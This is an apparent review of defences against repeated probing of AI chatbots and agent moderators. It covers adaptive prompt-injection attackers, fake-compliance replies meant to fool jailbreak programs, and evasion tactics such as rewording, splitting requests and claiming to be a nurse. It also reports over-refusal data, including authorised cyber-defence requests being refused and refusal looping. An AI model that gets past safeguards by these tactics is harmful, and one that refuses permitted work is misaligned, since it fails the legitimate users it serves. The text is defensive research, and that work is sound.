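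FORK keeps its rules in plain language. Decision rules specify when to approve or reject an action, and disclosure rules specify what a message should include and leave out. The moderator decides before it writes the message, so that the disclosure rules don't affect what it blocks.

Training starts without any learned rules and uses 65 pairs of goals. Each pair combines a harmful goal with a benign one in the same setting and with the same tools, so the moderator can't do well by rejecting every bank transfer. The attacker makes five attempts in a row, reads every message, and updates a list of tactics between rounds. If the harmful goal succeeds after a rejection, either a decision was too lenient or a message revealed too much. If the moderator refuses the benign goal, a decision was too strict. A language model studies these outcomes and revises the rules. Each side also faces earlier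 versions of its opponent, because a fix aimed only at the newest attacker could reopen an older weakness.

Several of the resulting rules address repeated probing. Under one, a rejected outcome stays rejected when it returns in new words, in pieces or through another tool. Another limits a rejection to the part of a request that was at fault, so that a corrected version can pass. A moderator with both rules would check at turn 5 of the schematic conversation whether the milder message still leads to the refused result. Under a disclosure rule for confidential lists, the moderator may say that the user's item isn't on the list, but it may not confirm or deny further candidates, because enough denials would reveal the list.

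Man and colleagues then tested the fixed rules on 474 new scenarios with three agents, allowing five attempts at each scenario. The average attack success rate was 78.4% without a moderator, 55.0% with the best of three existing defences, and 14.1% with the fixed rules. When no attacker was present, the agents completed 87.1% of benign tasks with the rules and 87.6% without a moderator.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the attacker. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark that replays fixed attacks, only 0.1% and 0.2% of attacks succeeded against the two strongest agents, even without a moderator. Against the adaptive attacker, the rates were 66.3% and 73.9%. Adaptation explains only part of the gap, because that attacker also had more attempts and could alter the user's messages as well as the tools' output.

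### Silence compared with explanation

Man and colleagues compared several versions of the moderator on the same scenarios to see what drawbacks explanations have. They used one agent, and a smaller model served as the moderator.

| Version | Attack success | Benign tasks completed under attack | Benign tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderator | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
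| Silent, no learned rules | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written instructions | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Complete FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| FORK trained with its messages hidden from the attacker | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

The hand-written instructions told the moderator not to reveal how it detects attacks, but its explanations still let the attacker succeed in about 43 more of the 474 scenarios than silence did. With explanations, the agent completed only about seven more benign tasks. With complete FORK, attack success was within 0.8 points of its rate under silence, and the agent completed 9.8 points more benign tasks under attack. Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker used in training couldn't read the messages, so a provider that develops its refusal messages without an attacker that reads them would probably miss the information they reveal.

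The nine-point increase may not come entirely from the attacker reading the explanations. Explanations also raised the success rate on AgentDojo, from 1.2% to 2.7%, even though the attacks there don't adapt to the moderator's messages. The absolute change is small, but the rate more than doubled. One possible reason is that an explanation helps a misled agent find another way to carry out the harmful action.

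Complete FORK also differs from the silent version in its decisions, so the table doesn't show how much the messages contribute. A second comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the moderator, separates the two effects. Learned decision rules with a fixed message left attack success almost unchanged, at 22.6% compared with 22.8%, and reduced the completion of benign tasks under attack from 64.0% to 60.1%. Adding the learned messages raised completion to 86.1%, with attack success at 22.1%. The learned messages therefore helped legitimate users a great deal without a measurable loss of safety. However, this comparison had no version with hand-written explanations, so it doesn't rule out that a strong model might explain its decisions safely without training. Each version also comes from a single training run.

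### What carries over to chat

In the scenarios above, the user and the attacker are different people, and the moderator has a copy of the user's request that the attacker can't change. A message can help the user without helping the attacker because they want different things. A chat moderator has no protected statement of the user's purpose. A nurse and an adversary may want the same facts about an overdose, and the moderator can't explain something to the nurse without also explaining it to the adversary.

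The closest test to chat is a set of 203 scenarios in which the attacker is the user. In these scenarios, FORK reduced the average attack success rate from 62.5% to 27.5%, a much smaller improvement. A weaker model applying the same rules reduced it further, to 19.0%, but the scenarios contain no legitimate requests, so they can't show whether it was too strict. On another benchmark, which includes benign tasks, the weaker model stopped fewer attacks and completed fewer benign tasks than the stronger one. Man and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of silence and explanation with attackers who are users, so the nine-point difference is not an estimate for chatbots.

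FORK bans conditions that a person can meet just by claiming to, and this rule is easier to transfer to chatbots. If a chatbot replies that it discusses overdoses only with medical staff, the adversary will claim to be a nurse in the next message. If it instead covers the warning signs and states that it is leaving out the amounts, it reveals where the limit is but not what to claim to get past it.

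### Pretending to comply

A moderator can go further than staying silent and give the adversary false information. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary refusals help automated attackers improve their requests. In their system, whenever the model refuses, a second model writes a reply that looks like the harmful answer but contains nothing usable, and a third checks that the reply is convincing. An attacker that registers the reply as a success stops trying, which reduces the number of attempts in the retry formula.

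On one set of goals, the success rate of an automated multi-turn attack fell from 54% to 29% on GPT-5 mini and from 100% to 9% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On GPT-4.1 mini, an output filter alone held the same attack's success rate to between 8% and 26% on four sets of goals, and adding the false replies lowered it to 2% or less. Zhao and colleagues say they took the success rates from the attack programs' own reports. But the defence works by making those programs count failed attacks as successes, so the low rates are hard to explain unless a further check removed the false successes.

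A person is harder to fool than a program, since someone who tries to use a worthless answer will soon notice. The greater objection is that harmless questions can also trigger the system. A nurse who asked about a dose, for example, could receive a convincing but false answer, which is worse than no answer. The test for side effects could not have detected this problem because it used ordinary instructions that the model had little reason to refuse.

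### Recovery after a mistaken refusal

Legitimate users also respond to refusals, and a policy should be judged partly by how well it serves them when they do. The benchmark *Useless but Safe?* contains 5,970 simulated conversations that start from 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. A checklist of about 18 items per request measures how much of the innocent information the user has received, and a separate grader rates the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

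The user follows a planned sequence of moves. Some moves clarify the user's purpose by explaining it, repeating the request with the purpose stated, or asking a related question that serves it. Others add nothing new, such as objecting to the refusal, rephrasing the request or acknowledging the reply. The table shows six of the 14 models. Replies rated 4 or 5 count as harmful.

| Model | Information after first reply | With purpose stated at the outset | By the end, with clarification | By the end, without clarification | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with clarification |
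|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

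On 13 of the 14 models, users who clarified over several turns got more of the information than users who stated their purpose at the start, although they also had more replies to collect it from. Replies to users who contested the refusal or only rephrased their request contained 7.1 points less of the information than the model's average reply.

The loss of safety ranged from about 4 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56 on Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations offer more chances for a harmful reply, which explains part of the loss. On GPT-5.4, the average of the highest harmfulness rating in each conversation rose by 1.3 with clarification and by 0.7 without it, so roughly half of the rise occurred even when the user gave no innocent purpose. The rest is also relevant to adaptive adversaries, because they can easily claim the same innocent purpose. But the simulated users didn't choose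 their moves based on earlier replies, and a real adversary might be more successful.

When a user explained the purpose of a request, the information in the next reply rose by 16.4 points above the model's average and its harmfulness by 0.32. Asking again with the purpose stated raised information slightly less, by 14.9 points, and harmfulness more, by 0.84. A moderator seeking clarification would therefore do better to ask why the user needs the answer than to invite a reworded request.

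Conversations that began with an outright refusal were about as harmful by the end as those that began with a partial or nearly full answer. The benchmark's designers conclude that a hard refusal at the start offers no lasting safety advantage. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because models presumably refuse the most dangerous-looking requests most often. If so, these conversations were riskier from the start, and the refusals may have prevented an even worse outcome. The result is still evidence against using the first reply to predict how safe a conversation will be.

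### Judging the answer instead of the request

A refusal-based policy depends on inferring the user's purpose from the wording of a request, so rewording the request can change the result. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that asked more plainly for instructions.

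Their alternative, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, assesses the reply. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance. Another, *h*, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the reply helps, either directly or by explaining the limit and offering something useful instead. Training rewards the product:

r = h · s.

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness, *h*, is low. The model learns to answer fully, answer only in general terms, or decline with a reason and an alternative. If the user openly states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse under the policy, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

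Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made replies safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends. Safety stayed about the same on openly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on those about illicit activities. The new model's safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

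GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other respects. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for repeated probing because an adversary who eventually gets an unsafe reply may find it less useful.

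Some tests would not detect that benefit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the model left out the dangerous details.

The comparisons by Yuan and colleagues score replies to fixed prompts, so no user adapted to what the model wrote. They therefore don't test the objection from the Stackelberg model that a safe partial answer can supply material for the next request. The nearest evidence on multi-turn behaviour comes from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini, which belong to the same family. Both gave harmful replies much more often in the longer conversations of *Useless but Safe?*, though far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3-Next-80B. The benchmark doesn't include a refusal-trained version of either model, so it can't show whether the training method helped or hurt.

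### The cost of a lock-out

A single moderator error does the most harm when the first refusal locks the user out, as in THRD. Suppose the moderator wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate messages and its errors are independent. A legitimate user then gets through 20 turns without a refusal with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the moderator locks 18% of legitimate 20-turn conversations. Without the lock-out, a legitimate 20-turn conversation would lose an average of 0.2 answers to errors. With it, the average loss is almost 2, because a single error also blocks every later answer.

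Waiting for a third refusal cuts the share of locked conversations to 0.1%, but only if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose instead that 5% of users work on a sensitive subject, and that the moderator wrongly refuses 20% of their messages and none of anyone else's. The overall error rate is still 1%.

| Lock-out after | 20-turn conversations locked, errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on 5% of users |
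|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal | 18% | 4.9% |
| 3 refusals | 0.1% | 4.0% |

When errors are concentrated in one group, the more patient rule hardly helps, locking out 79% of that group compared with 99% under the stricter rule. The assumed rates are not extreme for such a group. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition.

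A locked-out user also can't recover by clarifying a request, because the moderator no longer evaluates what they write. With agents, outsiders could trigger a lock-out by planting content, since *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that such content can make an agent refuse a legitimate task. The lock-out contributed only a small part of THRD's protection.

### Asking, narrowing, warning and ending

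Milder responses let the moderator act on weak evidence without treating every suspect as an adversary.

| Response | Effect on a legitimate user | What an adversary can do | Tests with adaptive adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | Loses one turn | Invent a purpose | Not a separate step in FORK, THRD or TRACE |
| Narrow the answer | Gets the safe part | Build on that part | In THRD and TRACE, together with refusals |
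| Warn | Gets a chance to explain | Learn that suspicion is rising | Not a separate step in FORK, THRD or TRACE |
| End the conversation | Loses the whole exchange | Start a new one | In THRD and with Lin and colleagues' forecaster |

Narrowing has the best support, but that support is indirect. Miah and colleagues tested TRACE's limited answers only in combination with its refusals, so the limited answers may have provided much of the protection or none of it. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to keep the decision threshold fixed and give the same adaptive adversary refusals in one condition and limited answers in the other.

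The evidence on ending conversations comes from tests with automated adversaries, each within a single conversation. Many attacks still succeeded when the moderator ended the conversation at the forecaster's first warning, partly because a moderator can end only the conversations it recognises as attacks. The tests also don't show how much protection remains once the adversary starts a new conversation.

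Asking clarifying questions is promising for legitimate users, but neither study tested a full exchange in which the moderator asks and the user answers. The simulated users in *Useless but Safe?* explained themselves without being asked, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's test of clarifying prompts ended with the model's first reply. Asking is also risky if the right answer gets the user everything the moderator would otherwise withhold. FORK's instructions forbid asking the user to confirm or authorize an action for that reason, whereas Mishra and colleagues recommend asking about intentions and later requiring confirmation. The two approaches are compatible if the moderator uses the answer only to choose among replies that would be safe to give to anyone. A nurse who mentions her ward could then get information about monitoring a patient, and an adversary who tells the same story would get nothing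 more dangerous.

Warnings involve a similar trade-off. A legitimate user who is warned that a conversation looks suspicious can explain or change course, but an adversary who is warned learns roughly where the threshold is, unless the provider randomizes the threshold. A mistaken warning harms a legitimate user far less than a mistaken lock-out does, so a moderator can warn on weaker evidence.

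## Field evidence: users, deployed chatbots and account enforcement

The evidence in this section is closer to everyday use than tests with simulated users, which can't show how a moderator's mistakes affect real people. It comes from students who needed help during a competition, people who rated or described refusals, an audit of current chatbots, and providers' records of banned accounts. Few of the researchers set out to study repeated probing, but many of the people they studied had good reasons to return to a sensitive subject, so the results are relevant to how a moderator should treat repetition.

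### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analyses 2,390 single requests from the defenders to three models from 2024. It is the source of the 12.2% refusal rate cited in the discussion of lock-outs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The organisers had authorised the exercise, so these are false-positive rates per request. The lock-out calculation assumed that a moderator wrongly refuses 20% of messages from people who work on a sensitive subject, which is very close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate.

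Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system's configuration and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

The study lists eleven security terms, such as "exploit" and "payload", and the models refused requests containing one of them 2.72 times as often as other requests. The request counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

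| Request | Refused | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Contains none of the eleven terms | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| Contains at least one | 30.5% | 118 |
| Contains at least one and says that the work is authorised | 50.0% | 10 |

Only about one request in twenty contained a listed term, so about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none. If a provider stopped its models from reacting to these terms, it would therefore prevent only a small share of the refusals. The study also found that a program given only whether a request contained a listed term or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.572. A program that used embeddings of the whole request reached 0.827.

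Refusals also clustered among requests with similar meanings. The models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. A defender's next question is likely to resemble the last, so the models would mistakenly refuse the same people repeatedly, which is the assumption behind the lock-out calculation.

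Requests that mentioned the competition or claimed authorisation were refused more often than the rest (21.8% compared with 11.6%). The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with deception. When they had a model remove the claims from the refused requests, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they reworded only refused requests, so chance could lower the rate but not raise it. The 50% in the table is based on about ten requests and deserves little weight. In the simulated recovery tests, stating an innocent purpose helped with newer models, so the problem may have faded.

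The 12.2% refusal rate is probably too high, because a program identified refusals by typical phrases and also counted vague or evasive answers. In a check of 200 replies, the program labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Applying that ratio to all the requests would lower the rate to about 8.5%. This correction is rough, because the sample had a much higher share of apparent refusals than the whole set and so can't be typical of it. The study also analyses each request separately, so it doesn't show how many students reworded a refused question and tried again, as anyone whose system was under attack might.

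### Ratings of a chatbot that declines

Mistaken refusals may also change what people think of a chatbot. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 599 adults in the United States in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each participant read 18 general questions and watched answers appear as if a chatbot were typing them. The chatbot declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of the answers it gave were deliberately wrong. When it declined, it told some groups only that it was unable to answer, and gave others a reason as well, either that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

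The table shows how satisfied participants were with the refusals themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals in 18 questions | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were twice as common, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Explanations therefore seem to be a poor remedy for a policy that refuses often.

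Participants disliked the individual refusals, but their overall ratings of the chatbot didn't differ reliably between the groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who gave a rating 0.41 points higher to the chatbot that never declined. A provider that tracked only its average rating could miss both effects.

Ratings of single replies can also mislead. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they judged the wrong answers less accurate than correct ones. A provider that trained a model on such ratings could teach it to guess instead of refuse. The same preference would lead raters to favour a moderator that sends convincing but worthless replies, as in the defence Zhao and colleagues proposed, over one that refuses.

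The refusals in this experiment concerned missing knowledge, and none implied that the user had done something wrong. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, didn't need the answers, and couldn't rephrase or go elsewhere. A nurse who needs to know about an overdose would probably mind a refusal more. So the stable overall ratings don't show that safety refusals are harmless to a provider's reputation. The experiment also can't show whether more refusals lead to more retrying.

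### Refusals in mental-health conversations

When people confide in a chatbot, a refusal can affect them beyond leaving their question unanswered. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

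The survey participants rated the effect of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64, below the neutral midpoint, and professionals gave 4.07, above it. Both groups together rated the long-term effect (4.07) more favourably than the short-term effect (3.49). But only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the rated scenarios came from news reports and online discussions, which overrepresent bad experiences.

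The interviews show how a refusal can hurt a user. One user told the chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to his information. A moderator that warns users about suspicious behaviour, or visibly records it, could cause the same worry in people who have done nothing wrong.

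Another user turned to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. To ChatGPT's provider, this would look as if the user had accepted the refusals and left. An adversary can do the same, and none of the trackers described so far would detect it, because competing companies don't ordinarily share their users' conversations. A fall in retries after a stricter policy may therefore mean only that people are retrying elsewhere.

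The interviewees disagreed about tone. One preferred an outright refusal to a gentle change of subject because she could at least tell that something she had said had triggered it. The same signal would also be useful to an adversary. Users made other, less risky suggestions, asking that the chatbot check what they meant before refusing and present the limit as its own instead of implying that they had misbehaved.

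The professionals generally supported referring people to human help. They also pointed out that a clinician would first ask why someone was making a request, and could repair the relationship after having to refuse. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. Sixteen self-selected interviewees can't establish how common these reactions are, but his case shows that a user's first response to a refusal may differ from their later view of it.

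Repeating the same refusal is unlikely to repair a conversation. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had simulated users become gradually more hostile or dismissive while discussing ethically difficult situations. They found a failure they call refusal looping, in which the chatbot repeats the same refusal while the user's emotions rise. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, and the users were programs, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it happens to people today.

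### A safety concern after a change of subject

In all these cases the chatbot withholds something the user asks for. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) instead audited how 17 current chatbots respond when a user declines the help they offer, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each chatbot. No real person in distress took part.

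The simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and discussed medieval history for ten messages. Nepal and colleagues define persistence as the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help.

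Every conversation contained a recommendation at the start, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. After the change of subject, 53.6% of conversations contained at least one further recommendation, and average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The table shows seven of the 17 chatbots. The first two columns give shares of conversations and the last gives a share of replies.

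| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals by the user | Any recommendation after the topic change | Replies after the topic change that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |
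| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

How long a chatbot keeps recommending outside help before the user changes the topic does not reliably predict whether it will do so afterward. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help almost as soon as the user declined, but it kept asking about the user's safety and returned to the recommendation in three-quarters of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early and almost never recommended help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help throughout but rarely asked how the user was.

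In 698 conversations, the chatbot had never stopped recommending help, so any later recommendation counted in the 53.6% merely continued the earlier ones. Even if all 698 contained a later recommendation, at least 670 of the other 1,852 must have contained one too. The chatbot therefore recommended help again in at least 36% of the conversations where it had stopped.

Chatbots also recommended help more often after the topic change when the first disclosure was more serious. They did so in 40.0% of conversations that had begun with a passive wish to be dead, 52.6% of those with active suicidal thoughts, and 68.4% of those with a stated intention to act. The messages about medieval history did not differ between these groups, so the chatbots must have been using the earlier part of the conversation. A model can evidently use an earlier disclosure after the subject changes without a separate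 tracker, although how reliably it does so varies enormously.

It is harder to tell how long the concern lasts, because a single recommendation anywhere after the topic change was enough to count, even one in reply to the request to talk about something else. The topic change also came soon after the disclosure for chatbots that gave up early but at least ten turns later for the most persistent ones, so the gap was not equally long for every chatbot.

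Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots and found the newer version less persistent in every pair. They conclude that developers shouldn't assume newer versions are safer over several turns. The warning is reasonable, but the results after the topic change were mixed. The share of conversations with a renewed recommendation rose from 58.7% to 76.0% between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and from 78.7% to 82.7% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but fell in the other three pairs. Persisting with a recommendation and returning to it later are different kinds of safe behaviour, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

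The audit used the models through a programming interface with no added instructions, and the consumer apps may have further safeguards. The user's refusals were scripted, whereas a real person might hesitate, explain or agree. All conversations were in English and switched to the same new subject. A language model classified which replies contained a recommendation, though a second model gave the same classification for 98.6% of them.

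For a moderator, the most important fact about these conversations is that the user is vulnerable and isn't trying to obtain anything disallowed. But the user repeatedly rejects the chatbot's advice and then changes the subject, which looks like a reset. A tracker that flagged this pattern as suspicious would misclassify the user, and a lock-out would cut off a person who may be at risk. The record should instead keep the reason for concern, so that the chatbot can respond with care if the subject comes up again.

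It is unclear how often a chatbot should repeat its advice to seek help. The audit measures whether a chatbot recommended help, but not whether anyone would accept it. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner presented themselves more often as the user's support, which Nepal and colleagues see as contrary to the aim of connecting people with human help.

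The results also don't show that a model would stay as cautious after a refused request as after a disclosure of distress. Training may make a model's caution last after a user discloses distress but fade after a question about weapons, or the reverse. Researchers could test this with the same design by having a user make a disallowed request, talk about medieval history and then return to the request.

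### Warnings and bans

Providers can also keep records after a conversation ends. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. OpenAI then assesses the accounts or conversations that these systems flag. Its rules prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, so repeated probing can violate the rules even if the chatbot refuses every time.

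Enforcement can be gradual. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings, restrictions on sharing content, and limited or terminated access as possible measures. Past or repeated violations are one factor in the decision. For certain violations, OpenAI first warns users so they can correct their behaviour, and it may deactivate the account if they do not correct it in time.

A moderator's mistakes can end up in a user's account record. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains that the company's systems may detect a violation in a user's prompt as well as in the chatbot's reply. A security student whose harmless questions repeatedly look dangerous could therefore receive a warning even if the chatbot answered none of them. A reviewer who reads the flagged messages in context may catch the error, but one who sees only the number of flags probably won't.

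Anthropic publishes figures on how often it reverses its decisions. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The table compares appeals in that period with those in the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

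The share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, more of those with a good case may have appealed, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

They don't give a false-positive rate per account either. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, there would have been about 42,000 mistaken bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million. The first figure is probably too low, because some wrongly banned users leave without appealing. The second is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed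 bans.

The 11.4 million accounts were banned for breaking any of Anthropic's terms, including by using the service from an unsupported region. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason, so it doesn't show how many accounts belonged to adaptive adversaries. One person who opened ten accounts and lost them all would also be counted ten times.

Even a count of bans for repeated probing alone would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out everyone the provider failed to notice. Suppose 1,000 adversaries use a service and the provider catches half of them. A year later there are 625, and it catches 80%. The provider bans 500 accounts in both years, but it misses 500 adversaries in the first year and 125 in the second. The number of bans can therefore stay the same despite a large improvement or, with the years reversed, a large decline.

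### Investigations of persistent users

Providers reveal more when they describe individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to surveillance. It reports that sophisticated, persistent actors continually test Anthropic's safeguards and try to evade detection. This is direct evidence that adaptive adversaries exist outside experiments, but it doesn't show how many there are or how many attempts they make. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says that they aren't typical.

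A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, which is reasonable for that purpose but favours people who left long, revealing records. Someone who spread a few careful questions over many accounts would be less likely to appear in the sample, or to have been banned at all.

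An account's history can reveal more than a single refused request. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes one user whom ChatGPT had refused to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, which suggested that an organisation was behind the plan.

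The case also illustrates a disadvantage of reacting too quickly. If the refusal came first, an immediate ban would have protected the service, but OpenAI might never have seen some of the later evidence. However, leaving a suspicious account open lets the user keep receiving help. Published cases give providers little guidance on how to weigh the two, since outsiders can't see what would have happened under the other choice.

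An account's history can also include requests from someone other than its owner. In one operation Anthropic describes, criminals stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's history would have mixed the victim's ordinary work with the criminals' requests. Suspending the account would have stopped the attackers but also cut off the victim. Linking accounts in replayed traffic is the reverse problem, since there one adversary uses many accounts.

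Even when a provider identifies the right person, it often has to infer intent. Fake dating apps built to defraud users leave little doubt, but a long series of questions about software weaknesses could come from a criminal, a student or a professional tester. Researchers who use banned accounts as examples of malicious users will therefore reproduce the provider's judgement, including its mistakes, in any classifier they train.

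The cases also don't show which measure worked. Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. If an operation later stops, any of these measures may be responsible. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well explain the absence, but the attackers may also have preferred other models, or Anthropic may have missed malicious activity.

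A provider could separate some of these effects by experimenting with milder measures. When evidence against an account is weak, the provider could randomly choose between sending a warning and monitoring the account more closely, then compare later violations and complaints. It couldn't responsibly do the same with people who appear to be planning serious harm. The comparison would also be misleading for bans, because a banned account has no further violations even if its owner continues from a new one.
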